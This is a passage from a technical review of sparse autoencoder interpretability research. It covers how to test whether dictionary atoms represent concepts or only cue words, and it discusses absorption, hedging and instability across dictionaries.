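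This excuse doesn't apply to the simpler version, in which every feature was equally common. The three weaker designs still explained about 67% of the variance, yet for BatchTopK only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%. So a dictionary can rebuild activations reasonably well even when almost all of its features are wrong, but only some designs fail this way.

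Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's success means much for real models, because frozen versions of TopK did nearly as well as the trained one on Gemma. That doesn't follow: if the tests on real activations are as insensitive as they argue, trained and frozen versions would get similar results whether or not the trained one had recovered the true features. TopK also had an advantage on a second artificial dataset, where features were correlated as they are in language. The frozen baselines don't show whether that advantage carries over to real activations.

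### Testing for chance associations

Random baselines for whole dictionaries don't identify which atoms to trust. With tens of thousands of atoms, some will seem related to any subject by chance. If none of a dictionary's 32,768 atoms had anything to do with religion, about 1,600 would still show a "significant" association with it at the usual 5% level.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method for this problem, called knockoffs. For each atom, the method creates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other atoms but no connection of its own with the property under study. A classifier then receives all the real and fake atoms together and learns to predict the property. Each real atom gets the score

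W = |weight of the real atom| − |weight of its fake|

If an atom has no real connection with the property, it and its fake are equally likely to get the larger weight, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of atoms with W below −t therefore estimates how many such atoms have W above t by luck. The researcher picks the lowest t at which this estimate plus one is no more than a chosen share of the number of selected atoms.

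Enkhbayar used the method to look for atoms that track sentiment, testing the 512 most active atoms of a dictionary for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method selected 129 atoms, with the permitted share of false discoveries set at 10%. He concludes that about a quarter of the atoms carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

The second half of that conclusion is too strong. An atom for legal terms should fail a test for sentiment, but that doesn't make it noise, and a real connection may be too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences. The 10% guarantee also depends on the fakes imitating the real atoms well. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, which produces negative values and almost never an exact zero, whereas an atom's strength is never negative and is often zero.

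Even with perfect fakes, knockoffs would only remove chance associations. An atom that fires on the word "brilliant" is really associated with positive reviews, so it should pass. For the same reason, an atom that fires on church vocabulary should pass a test for religion.

### What would count as a fair rival

A shared theme and a high label score are not enough to show that an atom stands for a concept, because atoms in these baselines get similar scores with no learned concept behind them. But two atoms can have the same score for different reasons, so the baselines do not show that the atoms of trained models fail to represent concepts, and neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues claim this.

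A high score can be weak evidence that an atom follows a subject rather than only its cue words. Suppose that 90% of atoms that follow a subject score high, and so do 85% of those that follow only its cue words. If we began by thinking the two kinds equally likely, a high score should raise our confidence that an atom follows the subject from 50% to about 51%, while a low score should reduce it to 40%. These percentages are invented, but whenever both kinds usually score high, a low score is more informative than a high one.

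A "religion" atom has to outperform a plain list of church words, and none of the baselines tests this. Random networks and frozen dictionaries test whether training contributed anything, and a trained atom could easily outperform them by responding to a well-chosen set of church words. On ordinary text, the atom and the word list would give the same result almost everywhere, so the comparison needs passages written to make their results differ.

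## Telling a concept from its words

To tell whether an atom detects religion or only church vocabulary, a researcher needs passages that discuss religion without using church vocabulary, or passages that use that vocabulary to discuss something else.

### Four ways to separate words from subject

There are four common ways to produce such passages. The table shows what an atom should do in each case if it responds to the subject, and what it should do if it responds only to cue words:

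| Test | Atom for the subject | Atom for cue words |
|---|---|---|
| Put cue words into a text about something else | stays silent | fires |
| Paraphrase a text without its cue words | fires | stays silent |
| Use one cue word in two senses | fires on one sense only | fires on both |
| Translate the text | fires | stays silent |

None of the four tests fully separates a concept from its words. Inserting three stray words makes a text less fluent whatever they mean, so researchers should also insert three neutral words for comparison. A paraphrase alters grammar, length and tone along with vocabulary. When "bank" changes its sense, the words around it change too. Translation replaces almost every word at once, but names and loanwords such as "Jerusalem" and "imam" often stay the same.

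Researchers often have a language model do the rewriting, and it may not change what they wanted it to change. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Google's Gemini rewrote texts to change how strongly particular atoms fired. For one atom, labelled as responding to punctuation such as periods and apostrophes, the rewrites changed the activation by only 1% on average, while the other active atoms changed by 22%. Either the rewrites kept the punctuation or the label was wrong, and the only way to tell is to read the texts.

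### Candidate atoms for reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied the first two tests to atoms that seemed to represent reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Other researchers had looked for reasoning atoms by comparing activations on this kind of text with activations on ordinary text. But written-out reasoning is full of phrases like "wait", "let me" and "therefore", so an atom that detected only these phrases would show the same difference.

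Ma and colleagues began with the usual selection. They took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of general web text, each at most 64 tokens long, and recorded every atom's highest strength in each passage. They then ranked the atoms by Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning − average on other text) / typical spread within the two groups

Ma and colleagues took the 100 atoms with the highest d as candidates. They did this for three layers each of Google's Gemma 3 4B and 12B and one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. For each layer they used two collections of reasoning, one on hard mathematics problems and one on questions from many fields, which made 14 main settings and 1,400 candidates.

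For the Gemma models, the two collections shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 candidates at any one layer. An atom for reasoning in general should have appeared on both lists, so this small overlap at the selection stage was the first sign that many candidates were not such atoms.

For the insertion test, Ma and colleagues found the tokens, pairs and triples of tokens on which each candidate fired most strongly. They put a few of them into web text in eight different ways, such as at the start, scattered through the passage, in place of other words, or together with the words that usually precede them. They compared 500 passages with insertions against 500 without, again using Cohen's d, and classified each atom by whichever method had the largest effect. Adding up the 14 settings gives these totals:

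| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Depending on the setting, between 45% and 90% of the candidates reacted to the insertions, including those with small effects. If the activations followed bell curves, a d of 0.2 would mean that a passage with the tokens activated the candidate more strongly than a passage without them 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A d of 0.8 would raise this to 71%. In each setting, 23 to 66 of the 100 candidates showed large effects.

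Counting only the best of eight methods makes chance results more likely, but with 500 passages on each side, fewer than one atom in 100 would reach a d of 0.2 by chance. The choice of model mattered much more. In two older Gemma 2 models, which Ma and colleagues tested separately, only 1% to 8% of candidates showed large effects.

Insertions can have a large effect on an atom and still leave its activation below the level it reaches on reasoning. For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the median activation was 26 on web text, 69 after the insertions and 144 on reasoning, so the insertions closed only about a third of the gap. They closed nearly all of it by average activation (417, 550 and 558), but a few very active atoms dominate those averages.

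### The search for counterexamples

The insertions had a negligible effect on 364 candidates. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these per setting, 248 in all, by having Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples. They gave Gemini an atom's top tokens and some passages that activated it, and Gemini proposed a pattern that the atom might detect. In each round, Gemini then wrote five passages with the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording.

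A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the atom reached at least half of the highest strength it had shown on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if the atom stayed below 5% of that strength. The search ended when there were three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then used the results to classify each atom as a genuine reasoning feature or not, and none of the 248 atoms qualified.

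Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One atom fired on instructions for ironing shirts, apparently because they described pressing the collars "separately" and treating the cuffs "individually". Another fired on a child's subtraction problem about stickers when the text began with the writer's plan for solving it, but not on a plain version that went through the same subtraction.

Other counterexamples are doubtful. One supposedly non-reasoning passage describes how the writer will explain some software, first defining the inputs and then explaining the calculation. Many readers would call that planning, which is a kind of reasoning. One paraphrase reduces a writer's thoughts about which areas of AI are advancing to the statement that generative AI is advancing, which removes much of the reasoning that an atom for reasoning would detect.

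The definition the atoms had to meet is also strict, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. A genuine reasoning feature has to fire reliably on reasoning, not fire on phrases that merely accompany it, and remain stable under any paraphrase that keeps the logic. These are sensible requirements for a concept, and close to the criteria for a "religion" atom. But an atom that meets them most of the time can still fail after ten rounds of searching. Suppose an atom misclassifies 10% of the difficult passages that Gemini writes. After 50 attempts of each kind, Gemini has about a 79% chance of having at least three counterexamples of each kind. If the atom misclassifies only 2%, the chance is below 1%.

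The actual searches were usually much shorter. In Ma and colleagues' figures for 153 atoms, 75% of searches took at most two rounds. An atom with a 10% error rate would fail that quickly only about once in 200 searches. Most of these atoms therefore had much higher error rates, if the counterexamples were genuine.

The experiments by Ma and colleagues include no positive control, such as the same search run on an atom whose meaning was already well established or on a probe trained to recognise reasoning. If a sound detector passed the test, zero out of 248 would be strong evidence against the candidates, but if Gemini could defeat that detector in two rounds too, the result would show mainly that the test is very hard to pass.

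The result also concerns single atoms chosen by contrast with web text. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model might spread its reasoning over many atoms, or combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning in one atom.

### Why a sparse dictionary may keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect atoms for cues. They model the activation on a passage of reasoning as

h = a·v + b·g

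Here v is a direction shared by every such passage, for example because they all contain "wait". The pattern g is spread over n other directions and differs from passage to passage, since people can reason in many ways. The numbers a and b set the sizes of the two parts. The dictionary has an atom for v and one for each of the n other directions, all at right angles to each other, so it could rebuild h perfectly without a sparsity penalty.

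With the penalty, and with all directions at right angles, each atom's strength z can be worked out separately. If the activation contains an atom's direction at strength x, the best z minimises

(x − z)² + λz

The minimum is at z = x − λ/2, or at zero if x is smaller than λ/2. The penalty therefore takes a fixed amount off the larger strengths and sets the small ones to zero. Ma and colleagues also allow negative strengths, which shrink towards zero in the same way.

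The shared direction loses this amount once. The varied part is divided among n atoms, each with a typical strength of b/√n, so it loses the amount many times. Suppose λ is 0.4b and n is 100. The penalty then takes 0.2b off each atom, but the typical strength is 0.1b, so only atoms with more than twice the typical strength remain active. A shared direction of strength b keeps 80% of its strength.

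Ma and colleagues prove that the dictionary recovers on average at most a share 2φ(u)/u of the varied part, measured by its squared size. Here u = λ√n/2b, and φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u. With λ still at 0.4 times b, the limits are:

| Dimensions of the varied part | u | Largest share recovered | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
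| 400 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

The last column comes from an exact formula in their proof. A similar theorem for TopK dictionaries gives a much weaker limit. With 10 active atoms and 400 dimensions, a TopK dictionary could still recover up to 38% of the varied part.

The theorem shows that sparsity favours what is constant over what varies, but the proof doesn't require the shared direction to stand for a word. If a language model had one direction that it used whenever a text contained reasoning, in whatever words, that direction would also be stable, and the penalty would preserve it equally well. Ma and colleagues conclude that sparsity favours cue words by assuming that the cue is the constant part and that reasoning has no direction of its own. They treat their theoretical model as motivation for their experiments, and it leaves out how training chooses the directions.

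### From reasoning to religion and finance

Reasoning is something a writer can do on any topic, rather than a topic itself, like religion or finance. The figures for reasoning atoms, including the zero, therefore do not show how many "religion" atoms would pass.

The problem with selecting atoms by contrast applies here too. Religious and non-religious texts differ in vocabulary and style as well as subject, so a high Cohen's d could come from any of these differences. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) ranks atoms by Cohen's d for topic, formality and sentiment, then checks the top-ranked atoms by listing the words that each atom's direction makes the model more likely to produce. An atom that detects only church vocabulary would easily pass this check.

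The insertion test needs a change before it can be used on topics. Ma and colleagues recorded an atom's highest strength anywhere in the passage, and in the setting they analysed most closely, insertion at the start had the largest effect for 70% of atoms. But a genuine "religion" atom could reasonably fire on "church", "prayer" and "holy" when they are inserted at the start of a football report, as it could on the first word of "Holy cow". It would be fairer to measure the atom in the second half of the football report.

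Paraphrasing should work better as a test for topics than for reasoning. People can disagree about whether a paraphrase still contains reasoning, but they would mostly agree that a description of fasting during Ramadan is about religion, or that a passage can still describe a company borrowing money without the word "bond".

For topics, the theorem could favour either atoms for cues or an atom for the topic itself. Religious texts vary greatly, but a few words recur in many of them, which favours atoms for cues. However, representing that a passage is about religion helps a language model predict many later words. If the model does this with a single direction, a sparse dictionary has a good chance of finding it.

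### New texts like the old ones

Feature sensitivity is a simpler measure that researchers can apply to thousands of atoms of any kind. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define it as the probability that an atom fires on texts similar to the ones that activate it. They gave a language model 15 short excerpts on which an atom fired, without a label for the atom, and had the model write 10 similar texts. The atom's sensitivity is the share of these texts on which it fires.

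In a dictionary of about one million atoms for Gemma 2 2B, most of the tested atoms did well. But of the 1,347 atoms with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were unreliable, firing on half or fewer of the new texts even though these closely imitated the atoms' own examples. Of those, 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million atoms compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. One possible cause is absorption, where a specific atom takes over a general atom's cases.

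Bad imitations do not explain the low scores. Annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate an atom with the atom's real examples, without knowing which texts had failed. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts.

A high score, on the other hand, does little to show whether an atom tracks a subject or only the words that go with it. Tian and colleagues illustrate their method with an atom for watermelons, and the new texts mention watermelons as the old ones do. If a "religion" atom's examples all came from sermons, the new texts would be more sermons, and an atom that detected only church words would fire on nearly all of them.

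Tian and colleagues' selection criteria also left out some of the most interesting atoms. They kept an atom only if it still fired on at least 90% of its examples after they cut each example to about 21 tokens. An atom that responds to the subject of a whole paragraph might well fail this requirement. This requirement and another, that atoms fire often enough to supply 15 examples, together excluded 79% of the atoms in the largest dictionary.

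*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures how often an atom that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it, then subtracts how often the atom fires on a paraphrase of some other text. Without the subtraction, an atom that fired on everything would get a perfect score. A person also checked that each paraphrase kept the original's meaning. To test whether an atom responds to the subject or only to particular words, the paraphrases would also have to avoid the original cue words.

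### Small edits

Changing a single word should hardly affect what a text is about. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for one-token changes that would switch chosen atoms on or off. The program found such changes for most of the atoms that could be either on or off.

The subject remained easy to find in the same activations. Li and colleagues trained a probe to recognise business news and applied it to the altered business headlines. Across three models, the share of headlines it missed rose by 0 to 1.8 percentage points. An atom's failure is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer represents the subject. It is less clear that the probe detected the subject itself, because the search changed only one of each headline's 5 to 10 tokens and left most of the business words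 in place.

A program that searches for the most damaging edit also finds changes a writer would almost never make, so Li and colleagues tried ordinary synonyms. A language model made 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced, and none of the replacements switched off any of the text's five strongest atoms. This suggests that individual atoms withstand ordinary synonym changes, but it is only modest evidence that they detect concepts, because the rest of each text stayed the same.

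The whole set of active atoms was less stable. After one word was replaced with a synonym, only 66% to 73% of the most active atoms were the same. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that extra context or a wrapper around a prompt changed the active set more than either of two local edits did. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the amount of change in the active set did not match people's judgments of how much the meaning had changed. An atom for the main subject can therefore stay active while many others change with the wording.

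### One word in two senses

Researchers can use a word with two senses to change the meaning while keeping the word the same. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same sense in both sentences, as in an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth. In the other half, the senses differ, as when one sentence is about astronauts in outer space. They checked whether the same atom fired most strongly on the word in both sentences, which should happen only when the word has the same sense in both.

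Most of their tests used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. Dictionaries separated the senses better from about the sixth layer on, which makes sense, since a model needs several layers to combine a word with its context. The ordinary ReLU design scored best overall, ahead of JumpReLU and TopK, even though both of those were designed to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer atoms.

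In the text about astronauts, the strongest atom on "space" made words such as "flight" and "gravity" more likely, while in the text about teeth, the strongest atom favoured "layout" and "occupied". These atoms clearly don't respond to the word "space" alone. But the neighbouring words also differ, and an atom that responded to "space" only when "astronauts" was nearby would pass the test even if it didn't otherwise represent the concept of outer space. The test can therefore rule out a detector for a single word, but not a detector for a group of words that occur together.

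Using only the strongest atom also has drawbacks. Minegishi and colleagues note that it may reflect something other than the word's meaning. And a dictionary whose atoms fired at random would score almost perfectly on the pairs with different senses, because its strongest atoms would nearly always differ between two sentences. It would fail on the pairs with the same sense, so the test needs both kinds of pairs.

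Other results suggest that only some atoms follow word senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 18% to 32% of the active atoms in each layer of GPT-2 did not distinguish the senses of a word, and that a dictionary four times as large did no better. One atom fired with similar strength on both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". The paper takes this as evidence that the atom encodes word form, but an atom that fires on so many different words is unlikely to depend on the form of any one of them. It might respond to something general, such as a grammatical role.

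*From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) replaced words with atoms in a search engine. Some atoms covered several synonyms, some helped to separate the senses of one word, and others were tied to a single word, such as "canada" or "february". Single-word atoms are useful in a search engine because someone who types "Canada" usually wants pages that mention Canada. Following one word is not a fault in an atom if it is labelled only as a detector for that word.

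### Across languages and into pictures

Comparing translations of the same sentences helps distinguish atoms that respond to a language from atoms that respond to the subjects people discuss in it. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same sentences in ten languages. To score an atom for one language, they took its average activation in that language and subtracted its average in the other nine. Since the sentences had the same meanings, an atom for Paris or cheese would score near zero for French, and only an atom for something about the language itself would score highly. For most languages, one atom scored clearly higher than the rest.

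These atoms could still have been responding only to long lists of French or Spanish words. To test this, Deng and colleagues put nouns from one language at the end of sentences in another. In Gemma 2 2B, a French or Korean noun on its own barely activated the Spanish atom. The same noun activated it more strongly after the beginning of a Spanish sentence, though less than a Spanish noun did. The French atom also activated less on French nouns when the sentence had begun in Spanish.

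This is one of the clearest positive results, because the atom's activation changed with the language of the passage while the noun stayed the same. The atom therefore did not depend on that word alone. The earlier Spanish words were still part of the input, which is compatible with the atom representing a language. The label can still be too narrow. In six layers, the second-best atom for French was also one of the two best for Spanish, so it may respond to something the two languages share.

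*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found many language-specific atoms, mostly in the middle and late layers. These atoms identified the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard tool. Other atoms do not depend on the language, and a "religion" atom should be one of them. If it fired on a description of a funeral in English, Korean and Arabic, a list of English church words could not explain the firing, but a list that included their translations still could.

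Pictures provide a stronger test than text, because most of them contain no words. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) describes an atom in a model for text and images that fires on photographs of dogs in boats and living rooms, as well as on texts that mention a dog or a puppy. A list of words cannot explain why it fires on the photographs. The same dictionary has an atom for pugs that fires only on pictures and one for Pomeranians that fires only on text, so atoms with equally natural labels can differ in how far they generalise. The researchers chose to present only a small set of dog atoms, so these examples do not show how common it is for an atom to fire on both pictures and text.

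A text can also describe something without naming it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) trained dictionaries on texts about animals that left out the name of the animals' class, such as "fish" or "bird". It then gave the model each class name and compared the 32 atoms that fired most strongly with the 32 that had fired most often on texts about members of that class. The two lists shared 15 atoms for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles. Since the dictionaries had never been trained on the class names, these atoms could not have been detectors for those words. Some of the overlap may come from atoms that fire on almost any text about animals. Comparing the atoms for "fish" with those for texts about birds would show how much.

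## When a concept and its company always occur together

A researcher can write a description of fasting that contains no church vocabulary, but a dictionary learns only from the texts in its training corpus. If two properties always occur together in those texts, the dictionary cannot learn to separate them through reconstruction.

Let v₁ be the direction that a language model uses for religious subject matter, and v₂ the direction for sermon style. Suppose every religious text in the corpus is a sermon, no other text sounds like one, and both directions have strength 1 whenever they are present. Every religious text then contributes v₁ + v₂. A single atom along this sum reconstructs it perfectly, so learning separate atoms for v₁ and v₂ would not improve the training objective. "Religion" and "sermon style" would describe that single atom equally well on every text in the corpus.

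If the strengths of the two properties varied independently, the activations would spread over a plane, which would show that there are two parts. But many pairs of directions in that plane could reconstruct the activations unless each property was sometimes nearly absent.

Training the dictionary on more varied text may solve the problem. The language model was usually trained on far more text than the dictionary, so it may have learned to separate the subject from the style. Adding encyclopedia entries and descriptions of Ramadan to the dictionary's corpus would then let the dictionary separate them too. But if the two always occurred together in the model's training text, the model may not have separate directions for the dictionary to find.

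### Sermons and other religious texts

Properties that mostly occur together are more common than properties that always do. Suppose now that sermon style never occurs without religion, but religion sometimes occurs without sermon style. A text has both with probability p and religion alone with probability q. The directions v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal unit vectors.

One dictionary has an atom along v₁ and another along v₂. A second dictionary has an atom along v₁ and a "sermon" atom along s = (v₁ + v₂)/√2, which also has length 1. Both rebuild every text perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. It depends on the total strength of the active atoms:

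| Text | Total strength with v₁ and v₂ | Total strength with v₁ and s |
|---|---|---|
| Sermon (probability p) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |
| Other religious text (probability q) | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the corpus | 2p + q | 1.41p + q |

If 4% of texts are sermons and 1% are other religious texts, the averages are 0.09 and 0.067, so training favours the second dictionary. The difference is 0.59p, which doesn't depend on q. Training therefore favours the "sermon" atom even when sermons are a small minority of religious texts, although the difference is then small.

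In the second dictionary, the atom along v₁ points exactly in the direction of religious subject matter, but it fires only on religious texts that are not sermons. Its top examples might be encyclopedia entries and news reports about bishops, so "religion" would seem a good label, but its recall for religion would be only 20%.

The "sermon" atom fires on exactly the same texts as an atom for pure style would, so a reader cannot tell from a list of its firings that half of its direction's squared length comes from religion.

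The same gain in sparsity can keep a "religion" atom inactive on Islamic texts. Islam is a kind of religion, while sermon style only accompanies the subject, but this difference doesn't affect the gain.

### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the training loss. Their proof also shows how training can reach full absorption gradually. If the "sermon" atom points along v₂ + δv₁, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), the "religion" atom only has to supply the remaining 1 − δ on a sermon. With atoms of length 1, the total strength on a sermon falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so every small step towards absorption reduces the penalty. Chanin and colleagues let the "sermon" atom grow longer than 1, so in their version the average penalty falls even further, to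 p + q.

The first test used artificial activations with four features, one occurring 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the common feature's atom stopped firing in those cases, and the rare feature's atom combined both features' directions.

Absorption can also be partial. When the common feature's strength varied, its atom still fired weakly alongside the rare feature. In one set of examples, the atom fired at 0.22 when the common feature had its usual strength of 1, at 0.12 when the strength was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. Weaker absorption also appeared when the rare feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time.

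To study real language models, Chanin and colleagues used spelling, because the correct answer is known for every token. One atom in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such tokens but not on "short", where an atom for variants of that word fired instead. The second atom's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first atom's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing the second atom greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Removing only the part of it that excluded the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

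They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active atoms. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts a case only if the main atoms are completely inactive and one other atom clearly dominates.

The arithmetic suggests that the "religion" atom will miss common and distinctive forms of religion, because a dictionary is likely to have separate atoms for them. Sermons, the Lord's Prayer and Ramadan may be examples.

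Looking for overlapping directions may not reveal this. In the sermon example, the two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.71 but never fire together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure of interference that multiplies two atoms' overlap by how often and how strongly they fire together. It is a reasonable measure of how atoms interact in a reconstruction, but it is zero for both dictionaries in the example.

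### Splitting and hedging

Feature splitting is similar to absorption but milder. In a larger dictionary, separate atoms for algebra and geometry may replace a single atom for mathematics. Chanin and colleagues found separate atoms for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". A classifier using both atoms detected the letter clearly better than a classifier using only one. Researchers can repair a split concept by finding all its atoms and combining them. Absorption is harder to repair because the missing cases may be scattered among many atoms that are not labeled with the concept.

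A dictionary with too few atoms has a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call hedging. Suppose there is room for only one atom for all religious texts, including sermons. An atom along v₁ would leave v₂ out of every sermon's reconstruction. Mixing in some of v₂ makes the reconstructions of sermons better and those of other religious texts slightly worse. Leaving out the penalty and the constant vector, the squared error is lowest when the atom points along v₁ + tv₂, with

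t = [√((1 − a)² + 4a²) − (1 − a)] / 2a

where a is the share of religious texts that are sermons:

| Share of sermons | Amount of style (t) mixed in for each unit of religion |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.88 |
| 100% | 1 |

Chanin and colleagues trained a one-atom dictionary on artificial data that matches the first row, and it learned a mixture of about a quarter. Raising the sparsity penalty did not help.

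An atom like this would have a misleading list of top examples. It fires 1 + t times as strongly on a sermon as on another religious text, so sermons would fill the top of the list even if they made up only 20% of the religious texts. If a secular graduation speech in the style of a sermon appeared later, the atom would also fire on it, at 24% of its strength on a plain religious text.

Hedging can occur even when neither property depends on the other. In the experiments, two features that tended to occur together got mixed, though a strong enough penalty prevented this when the correlation was weak. When two features tended not to occur together, the atom for one included a negative amount of the other, and the penalty made no difference. If religious texts seldom mention sport, for example, a "religion" atom might fire too weakly on a profile of a football club's chaplain.

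Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model by training dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 atoms. They added 64 new atoms to each dictionary and continued training it, along with a copy that had no added atoms. An atom that had been hedging should lose whatever part of its direction a new atom takes over. The old atoms did change in this way, by more than random directions would explain. The effect was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 atoms or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

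In one case, adding a single atom to a dictionary of 8,192 produced an atom that fired on web page code that loads style sheets. The old atom it displaced most fired on "rel", an attribute that specifies what kind of file a link points to. Style sheets are one such kind, so the old atom had probably been firing on them because the dictionary lacked a more specific atom.

Reducing a dictionary's size to avoid absorption tends to increase hedging. Matryoshka dictionaries have the same problem. They contain a nested series of smaller dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own, and this keeps general atoms active on specific cases. But the smallest dictionaries are narrow, so they hedge. Chanin and colleagues got better results on several benchmarks by giving each level about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one, but they do not expect this to eliminate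 either absorption or hedging.

Spare atoms can cause trouble even when each property sometimes occurs alone. If graduation speeches in the style of a sermon made up a share r of the corpus, the sparsity penalty with separate atoms for subject and style would be 2p + q + r. Adding a third atom for sermons would reduce it to 1.41p + q + r. Chanin and colleagues cite a similar case in which a dictionary with atoms for "red" and "triangle" also learns one for "red triangle".

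### Whether dictionaries find fixed units

If the atoms were a language model's real units, different dictionaries for the same model should contain the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on identical data in identical order, changing only the random starting values. They matched each atom in one dictionary with an atom in the other, and counted the two as shared if their encoder weights and their directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of atoms were shared for a dictionary of about 32,000 atoms trained on Pythia-160M, and 30% for one of about 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B.

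Even across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the atoms appeared in only one. These atoms had lower interpretability scores on average, but some scored very well. One, labeled "definite articles and other words commonly used in formal and legal language", scored 0.91, even though its closest match in another dictionary was a poorly explained atom for punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model truly uses. Dictionaries with a ReLU encoder and an ordinary sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK dictionaries.

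Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes. Some atoms from a larger dictionary improved the reconstructions when inserted into a smaller one, so the smaller one was incomplete. They also trained a second dictionary on the directions of the first dictionary's atoms and found that many were combinations of simpler directions, so the larger dictionary's atoms were not basic units either. Chanin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind in which an "Einstein" atom broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A "sermon" atom along v₁ + v₂ would break down in the same way.

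Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of fixed units. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, with non-negative strengths, and that the directions are far enough apart for the strengths to be recoverable. They call these directions atomic features. We call them basic features, to avoid confusion with the atoms that a dictionary learns.

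The uniqueness theorem concerns dictionaries that rebuild every activation exactly. None of these can use fewer than K atoms per text. One with M atoms that uses at most K per text must consist of the basic features themselves, and one with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K on some text. The theorem requires every combination of K basic features to occur, with enough variation in their strengths. In the example, sermon style never occurs without religion, so the theorem does not apply.

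Real dictionaries are usually too small to hold all the basic features, and they do not rebuild activations exactly. Peng and colleagues therefore add a recovery principle, under which a small dictionary with the right number of active atoms will recover the most common basic features, and larger ones will recover more. The principle again requires that, in every pair of features, each occurs without the other at least some minimum share of the time. If the most common feature is four times as common as the second, nine times as common as the third and so on, the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, though simulated dictionaries did much better.

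A further theorem shows that a large enough dictionary will have atoms that fire in nearly the same cases as each feature, even when one feature occurs only with another. This does not contradict the sermon calculation, because two assumptions differ. First, Peng and colleagues limit the number of active atoms instead of penalising their strengths, so silencing one atom has no benefit if the limit allows both. Second, they allow the accompanying feature to be stronger than the main one. Suppose a text contains v₁ + 2v₂. To rebuild it, the dictionary with the "sermon" atom would need 2(v₁ + v₂) − v₁, but an atom cannot have a negative strength. Whether absorption is possible therefore depends partly on whether sermon style can outweigh religious content in the model's activations.

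Even this theorem does not guarantee the directions. If we replaced v₂ with v₂ − v₁ and raised the "religion" atom's strength on sermons to compensate, we would get the same activations, and both atoms would fire in the same cases as before.

### Tests of the atomic theory

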